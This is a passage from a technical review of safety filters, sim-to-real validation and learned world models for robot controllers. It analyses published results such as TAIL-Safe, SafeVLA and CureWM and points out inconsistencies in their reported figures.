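Switching to a backup discards the controller's command. Filters based on quadratic programming instead make the smallest change to the command that satisfies a safety condition, which requires both the critic's value and its derivatives. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trains one network for the value and another for its derivatives, without a model of the plant. TAIL-Safe also relies on derivatives, but takes them from the critic.

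### TAIL-Safe from the twin to the arm

Ahmed and Begum recorded 45 human demonstrations for each of two tasks, picking a sweet out of clutter and moving an object into a bowl. They trained the controller on these demonstrations and ran it in the twin. They moved objects, added noise, and pushed some commands towards the boundary of the safe region.

Three scores between 0 and 1 describe each moment:

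- **Visibility** is high when the target object is near the centre of the camera image.
- **Recognisability** is high when the controller's own encoding of the image resembles its encodings of the demonstrations.
- **Graspability** is high when the command would bring the gripper close to a good grasping pose.

A small network, WeightNet, combines the scores $s_i$ into a safety margin:

$$h(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,s_i(s,a) - \tau.$$

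The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and change during the run, because a gripper hides an object from the camera as it closes on it. Suppose visibility is 0.1, recognisability 0.4 and graspability 0.9, with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5. Equal weights give a margin of −0.03. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give +0.22, which is more sensible for a gripper about to close. WeightNet learns the weights and $\tau$ by cross-entropy from the outcomes of whole runs.

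The critic then learns from discounted hindsight labels built on $h$. Squared error alone would leave it nearly flat far from the demonstrations, so Ahmed and Begum add a second term:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a) - (1 - \alpha\lVert a-a^*\rVert)\big)\big].$$

Here $a^*$ is the command from a successful run, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the permitted value falls with distance from it. The extra term penalises high predictions for commands far from $a^*$, so the critic's predictions peak near $a^*$. The critic's slope is also limited to 2.5, so that a tiny change in the command can't make the prediction jump.

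When the prediction is negative, the filter moves the command uphill in steps of fixed length:

$$a^{(k+1)} = a^{(k)} + 0.05\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a^{(k)})}{\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,a^{(k)})\rVert}.$$

It also clips each result to the arm's limits. In a separate test that started from 200 unsafe states, this kind of search succeeded 20% of the time with an unconstrained critic, 35% with the slope limit, and 100% with both the slope limit and the hill term. That test allowed 200 steps of length 0.2, while the filter on the arm is limited to ten steps of 0.05.

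The full system produced these success rates:

| Task | Runs per condition | Without filter | With filter | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Pick and place, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Picking a sweet, real arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Pick and place, real arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.85 |

### Testing the TAIL-Safe results

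The success rates on the real arm are the best evidence, because whether the arm picks up the right sweet doesn't depend on any label or critic. The improvement is much too large to be chance. But the evidence covers only two tabletop tasks with rigid objects and limited disturbances. Ahmed and Begum compared the rival methods on 480 recorded runs, so those methods never controlled the arm. Nobody knows whether lifting the gripper and retrying would have worked as well.

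Some of the reported percentages don't match the stated group sizes. A success rate of 25% in 50 runs would be 12.5 successes, and 23.3% of 200 would be 46.6. The percentages would fit 5 of 20 and 7 of 30, so some groups may have been smaller than the table states. This would hardly change the conclusion, but it makes the exact baseline uncertain.

The number of interventions in simulation is harder to explain. The filter intervened an average of 0.63 times per sweet-picking run, so it didn't intervene at all in at least 37% of runs. The controller succeeded in all of those, but it succeeded in only 20% of the runs that had no filter. Either the filtered runs had easier starting conditions or the researchers counted interventions in some other way.

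The detection scores are weaker evidence than they look. The critic had an AUROC of 0.999, but the margin $h$ alone also scored 0.999, even though it doesn't look ahead. This suggests that the labels for individual moments closely follow $h$, which favours any detector built on $h$. The 100% rate for successful corrections has a similar problem, because an "oracle" version of the researchers' own critic judged whether the corrections succeeded.

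Ahmed and Begum's project page describes the 270 test rollouts as held out, but it is still unclear whether WeightNet was trained on them. The page reports an AUROC of 0.962 for individual moments, lower than both figures in the paper (0.993 and 0.999).

The paper gives a false safe rate of 0.84% and a false unsafe rate of 1.58%. The false unsafe rate matches the appendix, where the critic rejected 128 of 8,133 safe moments. But the appendix also shows no misses among 18,844 unsafe moments, which doesn't fit the false safe rate. That rate may count runs instead of moments, since one missed run out of 118 would be 0.85%.

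The warning time matters more in practice. It is 410 milliseconds in the main text but 23 milliseconds in the appendix. The arm receives a command every 50 milliseconds, so a 23-millisecond warning might come too late for even one corrected command.

Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is also poor. The paper calls its calibration error of 0.37 reasonable, but a perfect score is 0. A detector that is right 99% of the time but reports only 62% confidence would have the same error. So the sign of the critic's output can still be accurate, but its size is a poor indicator of how likely a failure is.

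The twin predicted success for 8% of the real grasps that failed. These are false safe predictions, and Ahmed and Begum warn that their safe region may be slightly optimistic near contact. Without the filter, nearly 78 of the 100 real runs failed. If all of those were failed grasps and the critic had missed 8% of them, about six filtered runs should have failed, but none did. The 8% may come from other tests, or the critic may have caught errors that the twin did not predict. The underlying counts are needed to tell which.

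### Why most alarms can be false

Even if the error rates of 0.84% and 1.58% are correct, their consequences depend on how common unsafe cases are. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, then in a million cases the critic would detect 992 of the 1,000 unsafe ones, but it would also reject about 15,800 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be for unsafe cases.

| Share of cases that are unsafe | Share of alarms that are real |
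|---|---|
| 70%, as in the TAIL-Safe test data | 99% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

At 20 commands a second, a false alarm rate of 1.58% means over 1,100 false alarms an hour, and an operator would soon ignore them. Training data full of provoked failures hide this problem.

A filter acts on every alarm, so its needless interventions must be harmless. In the example, it makes about 16 needless interventions for every necessary one. If more than about one in 16 of the needless ones caused a failure, the filter would cause more failures than it prevented, even if every necessary intervention worked.

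Requiring two alarms in a row would remove some false ones, but the benefit would be limited because neighbouring moments look alike and tend to produce the same error. It would also delay every real warning.

### Choosing the threshold

A false safe usually costs more than a false unsafe. Let $C_{FS}$ and $C_{FU}$ be the two costs and $p$ the probability of failure. Letting the command through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FS}$, and intervening needlessly one of $(1-p)\,C_{FU}$. If interventions work, it pays to intervene when

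$$p > \frac{C_{FU}}{C_{FS} + C_{FU}}.$$

If breaking a glass is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop whenever the probability of breakage exceeds about 1%, even though nearly all of its stops may then be unnecessary. Similarly, an alarm that is real only 6% of the time is still worth acting on if missing a failure is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

This rule needs a reliable probability, which a poorly calibrated critic doesn't supply. An alternative is to set the threshold from failures that played no part in training. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe how this works with a danger score that is higher for riskier commands:

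1. Choose the largest acceptable probability $\delta$ of letting an unsafe command through.
2. Score $n$ held-out unsafe commands and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.
4. Refuse any command that scores at or above the threshold.

With 199 held-out failures and $\delta = 2\%$, the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. The method needs at least 99 held-out failures for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit, so engineers have to set aside much of their most valuable data.

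The guarantee applies to one unsafe command at a time. If a run contains 20 unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, a 1% limit allows an 18% chance that at least one gets through. The guarantee also requires the held-out failures to come from the same distribution as failures during operation, and simulated failures may not. A threshold can become wrong as conditions change, so *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts its caution during operation based on observed prediction errors.

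The procedure puts no limit on how many safe commands the filter refuses. The number depends partly on whether the camera encoding distinguishes safe situations from unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping examples with similar encodings and commands. If 150 of 1,000 safe examples share a group with at least one failure, any filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 15% of the safe examples to block every failure. A trained classifier can separate cases within a group unless their encodings are identical.

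They compared three ways of using the safety labels in a simulated navigation task, all at the same $\delta$. In the first, a classifier reads the encoding of a finished world model. In the second, the labels help train the world model. The third uses a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. This third method refused the fewest safe commands and let the robot reach the most goals. A world model's encoder learns to predict what comes next and may drop details that matter for safety, such as the position of a small obstacle.

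### Retraining the controller

Engineers can also make the controller itself safer, so that there is less for a filter to correct. A common method gives each safety violation a cost and limits the expected total. Let $J_r$ be the expected reward for the task, $J_c$ the expected cost and $b$ the permitted cost. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-J_r(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - b\big)\Big],$$

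where $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters and $\lambda$ is the price of a violation. After each round, $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $J_c - b$. If the limit is one violation per run and the controller averages five, the price rises until violations cost more than they gain. If the average falls below one, the price drops again. Once training is finished, the controller simply issues commands, with no alarm and no check.

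Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to simulated household robots that follow written instructions. To provoke violations, they used a collection of 150,000 generated indoor scenes, some with narrow corners, fragile items packed together, or objects such as a knife balanced on an edge. Each violation is scored 1. If a violation develops over several steps, the score is assigned to the last one, so the training algorithm has to infer which earlier commands caused it.

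The table compares the result with FLaRe, a method that trains for the task alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost per run, FLaRe | Safety cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly, so on these tasks the robot became safer without performing worse. But it still caused about eight violations per run when fetching objects. The constraint also limits only the average, so occasional runs can still be very bad. And because the costs come from a simulator, they may be too low, so SPiDR adds a penalty where simulators give different results.

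According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), penalties on average cost tend to leave some violations or make a controller overcautious. Its method uses a safety critic to decide when the controller trains for the task (in states rated safe) and when it trains to recover (near unsafe states). Across five sets of tasks, the safety cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 0.13 higher. However, the critic learns from a vision-language model's scores, so if those scores are too generous, the critic could rate unsafe states as safe.

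### Collecting new runs after each change

If a retrained controller passes a glass on the left instead of the right, the existing records show little about what can go wrong on the left.

A filter also leads to new situations, even though it doesn't change the controller. TAIL-Safe's critic learned what happens when the original controller continues after a given command. With the filter active, later corrections may prevent a failure that the critic predicts. A corrected command can also move the arm into a pose that no training run contains, where the critic may wrongly predict either success or failure.

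DAgger, described at the start, is an early method for this problem. It collects new data with each controller and retrains on all the data gathered so far.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one controller in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single controller on the data from all $N$ rounds, and the other symbols are as before. The extra cost grows in proportion to the run length $T$ instead of $T^2$. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The result doesn't guarantee that the last controller is the good one, so the method ends by testing all of them and keeping the best. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have.

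DAgger can keep old examples because the expert's command for a state stays correct whichever controller reached it. But a hindsight safety label can become wrong when the controller is retrained, as in the braking example. In a simulator, engineers can restart the new controller from the old states and replace the labels. The failure predictor for the wrench is likewise valid only for the controller whose runs it was trained on.

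Adding only the new failures to the training data makes failures more common there than in the current controller's runs. Suppose the first round has 500 runs with 200 failures, and the retrained controller then fails in 50 of 500 new runs. Adding only those 50 gives a dataset in which 45% of the runs fail, although the current controller fails 10% of the time. A predictor trained on it will raise too many alarms.

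A critic's training data would instead keep the old failures from situations that the new controller handles well, without any of the successes that show the improvement. Each round would shrink the region the critic classifies as safe, so the filter would halt the machine more and more often. A controller can also lose skills it had already learned if its new training data consist only of corrections to recent failures, which is one reason to train on the whole collection each time.

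Engineers should therefore keep the successful runs from every round as well, and record some simulated runs with the filter switched off.

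## Measuring how well simulated failures match real ones

Every monitor, filter or controller trained on simulated runs inherits the errors in the runs' labels. Running more simulations doesn't expose these errors, because the same simulator labels the new runs. Engineers have to repeat some of the runs on the plant or a same-type device and count how often the outcomes match.

### The paired test

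1. Choose simulated runs that failed and simulated runs that ended safely, including some with a narrow margin.
2. Set up the same cases on the physical machine, with the same controller version, starting state, load, disturbance and definition of failure.
3. Run each case, more than once if time allows.
4. Count the pairs in a two-by-two table.

| | Failed on the machine | Safe on the machine |
|---|---|---|
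| **Failed in simulation** | $a$: real failure, correctly predicted | $b$: false unsafe |
| **Safe in simulation** | $c$: false safe | $d$: correct safe label |

**Precision** is the share of simulated failures that also happen on the machine. **Recall** is the share of the machine's failures that the simulator predicted. Anyone who trains a safety filter also needs the share of simulated "safe" labels that are wrong:

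$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad \text{wrong safe labels} = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

Engineers who test runs that narrowly avoided failure more often than other safe runs have to correct for this, as they do with provoked failures. Suppose 9,000 simulated runs ended safely with a wide margin and 1,000 with a narrow one. Engineers repeat 50 of each on the machine, and one wide-margin run and ten narrow-margin runs fail. The raw failure rate is 11%, but wide-margin runs make up 90% of the safe labels, so the estimated share of safe labels that are wrong is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$.

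Engineers need many runs to show that very few of the safe labels are wrong. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, they need to test 299 randomly chosen cases without a failure.

### A rover that left the track

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, ran a paired test on the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose neural network uses a front camera to steer along a track edged with coloured tape. They added noise to at most ten small round patches of the camera image, which together covered less than a tenth of it. They searched for patches that changed the steering a lot while altering few pixels.

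Of the 600 disturbances tried in simulation, 60 were chosen for the real rover. Thirty had sent the simulated rover off the track, ten of them quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten late. The other 30 had looked harmless, and ten of these altered few pixels, ten an intermediate number and ten many. Each disturbance ran twice in the simulator and once on the real rover, which gives 120 comparisons.

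| | Left the real track | Stayed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| **Left the simulated track** | 58 | 3 |
| **Stayed on the simulated track** | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 failures the simulator predicted, 58 were real, a precision of 0.95. It predicted 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 0.67. Of the 59 cases it labeled "safe", 28 (47%) were real failures, and a model trained on those labels would have been taught to treat them as safe.

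Sohail and colleagues describe the 28 as perturbations that appeared benign in simulation, but the table counts each perturbation twice, so there may be as few as 14 distinct perturbations. If the 59 labels amount to about 30 independent cases, the 95% range for the share of wrong labels is roughly 30% to 65%.

The 47% also applies only to an equal mix of small, medium and large disturbances from a search designed to upset the steering. Safe labels from ordinary driving would presumably be wrong much less often, since the rover could complete its laps when nothing disturbed it.

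Recall also depends on the share of chosen disturbances that had failed in simulation. That share was half in this sample, but about 70% in a typical search. With the same simulator and the same error rates in each row, recall would be 0.82 if the share were 70% and 0.18 if it were 10%. Precision and the share of wrong safe labels don't change with this mix, provided that the chosen cases are typical of their row.

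The pairing is also a problem because the simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues used different layouts to test whether the disturbances worked on more than one, and they cite the tighter turns to explain why the real rover usually left the track sooner. But the turns could also explain some of the false safes, since a disturbance that does nothing on a long straight may matter in a bend. They suggest sensor noise, friction, lighting and camera behaviour as causes, but the test can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the track's shape.

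The definitions of failure differed too. In simulation, the rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. On the real track, it failed only when both front wheels crossed the tape and the tape disappeared from the camera image. The 47% therefore measures the effect of everything that changed between the two settings, and the simulator alone could account for considerably less.

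For disturbances that caused a failure in both settings, the simulated and real failure times had a correlation of 0.617, so the simulated time accounts for about 38% of the variation in the real one. The correlation is strong enough to help decide which failures to examine first, but too weak to predict how many seconds of warning a monitor would have.

The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value of 2.5 in ten million suggests. That p-value is consistent with a sample of 58 pairs, but the paper counts only 27 disturbances that failed in both settings. With 27 pairs, the p-value would be about 6 in 10,000.

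### Replaying only the failures

Many teams rerun on the real machine only the tests that failed in simulation. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) with SaFUZZ, a program that tests small-drone software by sending commands at awkward moments, for example when a pilot tries to take control during takeoff. Of 11,160 simulated flights, 77 ended in failure, and the researchers sorted these failures into 11 kinds.

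Three kinds of failure were labelling mistakes, because the rule that judged the flights didn't account for the autopilot treating certain commands as the same one. Six of the eight genuine kinds were flown on a real drone. The other two were left out because one depended on GPS conditions that couldn't be controlled and the other risked a crash.

Four of the six failures recurred. The drone ignored a command to land while it was hovering. During takeoff it ignored a pilot who tried to take over, and it ignored a command to return to its launch point. In the fourth, it switched rapidly between automatic flight and landing, and the pilot had to step in to save it.

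The other two kinds involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a safety action when the drone crosses it. In simulation, the drone crossed the boundary and then failed to respond when the pilot tried to take control, but the real drone responded correctly. Chambers and colleagues attributed the difference to a crude simulation of the geofence.

Timing is another possible explanation. In the takeoff test, the simulated drone always ignored the pilot's command if it came within the first second, ignored it in 65% of runs if it came after one to five seconds, and never ignored it after that. In the field, a pilot sent each command by hand when a colleague said to, so a delay of a few seconds could have kept a real failure from occurring.

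Precision was therefore four out of six, with a 95% range from 22% to 96%. Recall cannot be calculated, because all six cases came from the top row of the table and nobody replayed any of the 11,083 flights that had passed. Replaying more simulated failures would not help, because false safes are all in the bottom row. A simulator that missed half of all real failures could have the same precision as one that missed none.

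The developers' own records are an indirect check on whether SaFUZZ missed any failures. Over 18 months and hundreds of real flights, the developers had found one of the seven known failures related to flight modes and only one other, in a feature that they had added later. The records therefore give no sign that SaFUZZ missed a failure, but the developers had overlooked six of the seven known ones, so they could easily have overlooked others.

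The one surprise in the field tests was that the real geofence behaved inconsistently and often reacted earlier than expected. The team noticed this while checking something else. Replaying a sample of simulated passes is a way to look for such differences on purpose.

### A light that goes off a moment late

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, concentrate on the bottom row. They study AI agents that use a language model to operate household devices, and they define **false clearance risk** as the probability that a case fails in reality after the simulator has passed it:

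$$\text{FCR} = P(\text{real failure} \mid \text{simulated pass}).$$

In a paired test, $c/(c+d)$ estimates this risk. For the rover's sample it is the 47%.

In the largest set of trials, scripted commands switched real lights on and off. All 240 had passed in the simulator. The number that failed on the real lights depended on what the researchers checked and when.

| Check on the real light | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
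|---|---|
| State in the home software when the command returns | 240 |
| State in the home software after a chosen delay | 20 |
| Camera image after the same delay | 42 |
| State after everything has settled | 0 |

All 42 failures seen on camera occurred when a light was supposed to turn off and the check came within a quarter of a second. The false clearance risk for the same set of trials is therefore 17.5% if a late switch-off counts as a failure, or zero if it doesn't. A slight delay doesn't matter for a lamp, but if a fuel valve has to close within a tenth of a second, a test that waits for the valve to settle would wrongly label a slow valve safe.

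The pattern was similar when a language-model agent chose the commands itself. The camera showed 12 failures in 32 trials that the simulator had passed, and none remained after the lights had settled.

Zhan and colleagues also allow a third result, "abstain", for trials that nobody can judge. Before each session, the camera had to distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one clearly enough, and it failed this check at dusk and in bright midday light. Counting such trials as agreement would make the simulator look more accurate than it is. A paired test on a robot also needs this category, for example when a gripper hides the glass at the critical moment.

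The next step was to predict which passes would turn out to be false. For each kind of case, they took $n$ passes, counted the $k$ that failed on the real devices, and estimated the risk as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n + 1}.$$

With no failures in 30 trials, this gives an estimate of 1.6% instead of zero. They fixed the estimates in advance and tested them on a new arrangement, in which a door sensor controls a lamp. The passes in this test came from the real home software connected to virtual devices. In all 11 sessions, the estimates predicted failures better than a baseline that used only the device path and the delay.

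A simpler method, a table of each device's past delays, did even better in seven of the eight sessions in which the researchers kept the lighting constant with curtains. False safes evidently follow patterns that a few hundred physical trials can reveal, but these results come from one home and one new arrangement.

The rate also depends on the installation. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances in the reported or settled state, because the software there reports a change only after the device confirms it. The cameras at those sites were too slow to check what happened in the first fraction of a second.

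### Asking several simulators

Because physical runs are expensive, engineers may try a second simulator first. A failure that appears in several independently written simulators is less likely to be an artefact of one. If each of two simulators wrongly reports a failure in 5% of safe cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of safe cases. If their errors have a common cause, such as the same simplified friction, both can still be wrong in 5%.

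Counting a failure only when two simulators agree on it increases the number of real failures missed. If each simulator independently misses 30% of real failures, engineers will miss 51% if they count only failures that appear in both, and 9% if they count failures that appear in either. Agreement is a good rule for deciding which faults to report to developers, but for safety data, engineers should label a case safe only if it is safe in every simulator.

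In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three learned controllers that keep a car in its lane. Their method, MultiSim, generates roads, runs the controller on each road in two driving simulators, and favours roads on which the car strays by a similar distance in both. They then reran selected failures five times each in a third simulator and called a failure valid if it occurred every time.

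On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid. An earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then compares the results reached 65%, and a search in one simulator reached 47%.

The last figure comes from a harder test, because each failure from one simulator had to recur in both of the others. For one controller, the best single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair. The main benefit of using the pair for that controller was that engineers had fewer artefacts to sort through.

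The best pair of simulators depended on the controller. BeamNG and Donkey produced 99% valid failures for one controller and 98% for another, but only about 25% for the third. For that controller, BeamNG and Udacity produced 80%. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that BeamNG and Donkey expose control errors because their physics differ, while BeamNG and Udacity expose perception errors because they render the scene differently. This explanation is plausible but untested, so it gives engineers little basis for choosing a pair in advance.

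The study used no real car, so "valid" only means that three simulators agree. They could all leave out the same thing, as happened with the lights, where a second simulator gave the same result as the first in every case both could evaluate. The first simulator had passed 160 of the trials in this comparison, but the camera showed failures in 30 of them (18.75%). The second could evaluate only 120 of the 160, because its clock advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and 21 of those failed (17.5%). Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the risk of failure slightly, but only by excluding a quarter of the trials.

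When simulators disagree, at least one of the labels is usually wrong. Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to predict such disagreements so that MultiSim could skip those roads and save time. The skipped roads lay between regions where the car clearly passed and clearly failed. For safety data, these roads are good candidates for a physical run, since one of the simulators may have wrongly labeled them safe.

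### Finding the moments where a small error matters

The differences between a simulator and a machine often resemble small errors in the command. Engineers can therefore look for the moments at which such an error would change the outcome. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, propose a score for this, called SCRIM:

$$C_{\epsilon}(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j}\ Q(s,\,a+\delta) - Q(s,\,a).$$

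Here $a$ is the expert's command in state $s$, and $\delta$ is a disturbance of at most $\epsilon_j$ on each axis $j$. A learned model, $Q$, estimates how badly the run will end, with higher values for worse outcomes. Another model learns which small disturbance does the most harm. Apart from discounting, $Q$ is minus the probability of success, so if the worst disturbance cuts that probability from 95% to 40%, the score is 0.55.

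In a simulated task with a hammer, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. A small error at that point can ruin the grip, but the robot can correct the same error if it happens earlier in the approach. Two simpler measures, distance to the hammer and the size of the command, did not single out this moment.

Ciftci and colleagues use the scores to select and weight training data. The scores could also help choose cases for a paired test, because a safe label is more likely to be wrong if the run passes through a moment with a high score. For example, the two Franka arms that differed by about 26 mm in the replay test would probably both reach towards a hammer without trouble, but one might miss the handle.

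A simulator's scores depend on its physics. If simulated fingers hold a handle more firmly than real ones would, the score for a poor grip will be too low. Before relying on the scores, engineers should check that real failures cluster where the scores are high.

### What causes the mismatches

If the controller fails less easily in the simulator than on the real machine, some unsafe cases will be labeled safe (false safes), and if it fails more easily, some safe cases will be labeled unsafe (false unsafes). Most causes of mismatch can produce either error, but some usually produce one of the two.

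| Cause | Usual label error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | False safe | Simulated fingers hold an object that would slip out of real ones |
| Friction | Either | Too much grip hides a skid, and too little causes one that wouldn't happen |
| Delay | False safe | A simulated command takes effect at once, but the real machine is still moving |
| Sensing | Mostly false safe | The controller copes with clean simulated images but not with glare |
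| Missing or crude functions | Either | A poor copy of a protective function adds failures, and a missing hazard hides them |
| Random variation | Either | A case that fails now and then happens to end safely |

Errors in simulated contact are probably the most common source of false safes for robot arms, including the failed grasps that Ahmed and Begum's twin had passed as safe. Errors in simulated friction and braking can produce either false safes or false unsafes. In the braking example, the simulated brakes were too strong, which produced a false safe, but brakes that were too weak would have produced a false unsafe.

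Differences in delay mostly cause simulators to miss failures, because simulators tend to respond faster than real devices. This was clearest with the lights, where the simulator treated each change as complete while the real lamp was still glowing.

Sensing errors can create failures as well as hide them. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane near the end of a road, which it didn't do in the other two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues think the way BeamNG draws the end of the road may be responsible. They also noticed that the car steered less sharply in Udacity than in the other two, which could explain why so many failures appeared only in Udacity.

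Functions missing from a simulator are harder to find than wrong values, because there is no setting to correct. The drone's crude geofence produced false unsafe labels. A simulator without glare or loose cables will produce false safe labels, and the simulated records won't show that they are wrong.

Random variation affects every paired test. A case that fails in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of ending safely in a single run, and a 33% chance of doing so five times in a row. The rover's table shows some of this variation. The simulator produced 61 failures in 120 runs, and since every disturbance ran twice, an odd total means that at least one disturbance caused a failure in only one of its two runs. Each disturbance ran only once on the real track, so nobody knows how often the rover would have repeated its result.

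When a case fails in the simulator but not on the real machine, or the reverse, engineers should repeat it in both settings and check the rule that labelled it before blaming the simulator's physics. They can then set one simulator value at a time to what they measured on the machine and run the simulation again. If the measured delay alone turns a safe simulated run into a failure, as on the real machine, delay is enough to explain the mismatch, though another value might have the same effect. If no measured value changes the result, the simulator probably lacks something that the real machine or its surroundings have, and engineers should look for it first in the recording of the physical run.

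## When the simulator is itself a learned model

A world model is a neural network that learned from recorded runs how a scene changes after a command. It has no friction or delay setting that engineers could correct after a paired test. Its errors depend largely on what the recordings contain, and most recordings contain few failures.

### How a world model produces a rollout

Only the first observation comes from outside the model. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, describe the rest of the loop, which in simplified notation is

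$$a_t \sim \pi(o_0,\dots,o_t;\ g), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1},\dots,\hat{o}_{t+H} \sim p(o_0,\dots,o_t;\ a_t,\ g).$$

Each observation $o$ consists of camera images and joint positions. The controller $\pi$ reads the observations so far and the instruction $g$, and issues a short series of commands $a_t$. The world model $p$ predicts the observations for the next $H$ steps. The controller then issues new commands based on these predictions, and the loop repeats until the run ends.

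Since every prediction becomes an input, an early mistake can spoil the whole run. If the gripper closes beside a mug but the world model shows the mug in its grip, the controller will carry the imaginary mug to the shelf, and the later images may all be consistent with a successful grasp. In Wang and colleagues' tests, runs took about 25 rounds of this loop on one robot and more than 80 on most tasks in a harder set.

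Many world models return only images. The controller may then have to use its own last command in place of a measured joint position, which hides any difference between commanded and executed motion. ProWorld predicts both images and joint positions.

### Why the predictions favour success

In a successful demonstration, the gripper closes around a cup and the cup rises. If each starting image appears with only one series of commands, a model can predict the outcome from the image without using the commands.

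Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that, in a simplified case, training doesn't force the model to learn what a different command would have done. Suppose the data contain one command $a = \pi(x)$ for each situation $x$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$, the predictor $h(x) = f(x,\pi(x))$ fits the data equally well without taking the command as input. The model may still learn something about the effects of other commands from similar situations.

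If the data instead contain the same situation twice, once with a successful command and once with a failing one, a model that ignores the command must give both the same probability of success. Its average cross-entropy loss is lowest when that probability is 50%, which gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on each example. A model that uses the command can bring both losses close to zero.

Tests of released models confirm that they respond weakly to commands. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with simulated grasps, about half of which involved failures. They measured the average distance in the image between points on the object and their true positions. This error was 8.40 pixels for the best model and 9.38 pixels for simply repeating the first frame. Two models did worse than the repeated frame.

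They also gave one model, NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano, two series of commands from the same starting image, $A$ and $B$, and measured the error in the difference between the predicted futures:

$$E_\Delta = \text{mean}\Big[\big((\hat{I}^B - \hat{I}^A) - (I^B - I^A)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is the recorded video and $\hat{I}$ the predicted one. The model's error was 7.35 (in thousandths), compared with 6.06 for a frozen image, which predicts no difference at all. In these tests the objects mostly stayed near their starting positions, so the evidence is for insensitivity to contact more than for a bias towards success. The bias itself is clearest in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

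### Altering successful demonstrations

Their method, CureWM, produces the contrasts that ordinary demonstrations lack.

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approach, grasp, carry and place.
2. Keep the commands up to a chosen moment, then alter them in one of six ways: overshoot the object, let it slip while carrying it, shake on contact, grip too weakly, release too early, or tilt the wrist. Repeat this at several severities.
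3. Execute each altered series from the corresponding starting state, in a conventional simulator or on a robot, and record whether the task fails.
4. Use a type of alteration only if its failure rate never drops as the severity rises.
5. Add the failed and the successful replays to the original data and continue training the released model, without changing its architecture or loss.

Step 3 is essential because an altered run often succeeds anyway. On LIBERO-Goal, one of the four LIBERO task suites, 580 of the 822 training replays succeeded. When Xu and colleagues skipped this step and labelled every altered run a failure, the model scored only 10.3% of the failures in its training data as successes, which looked better than CureWM's 16.9%. But on held-out failures, it scored 57.9% as successes, compared with 30.2% for CureWM. It had also learned to give low scores to successful commands.

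The LIBERO experiments used Cosmos Policy, a network that controls the robot and predicts future images and a value for expected success. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a predicted success. They tested the model on 484 failed and 1,196 successful replays, made from demonstrations they had not altered for training.

| LIBERO-Goal | Further training on official data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
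| Failures scored as successes | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successes scored as failures (false alarms) | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Average value of successes minus failures | 0.003 | 0.282 |

The original scores had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, so the improvement is substantial. But 30.2% was the best result from four training runs, which averaged 37.9%. Also, 431 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations the model had already seen in unaltered form.

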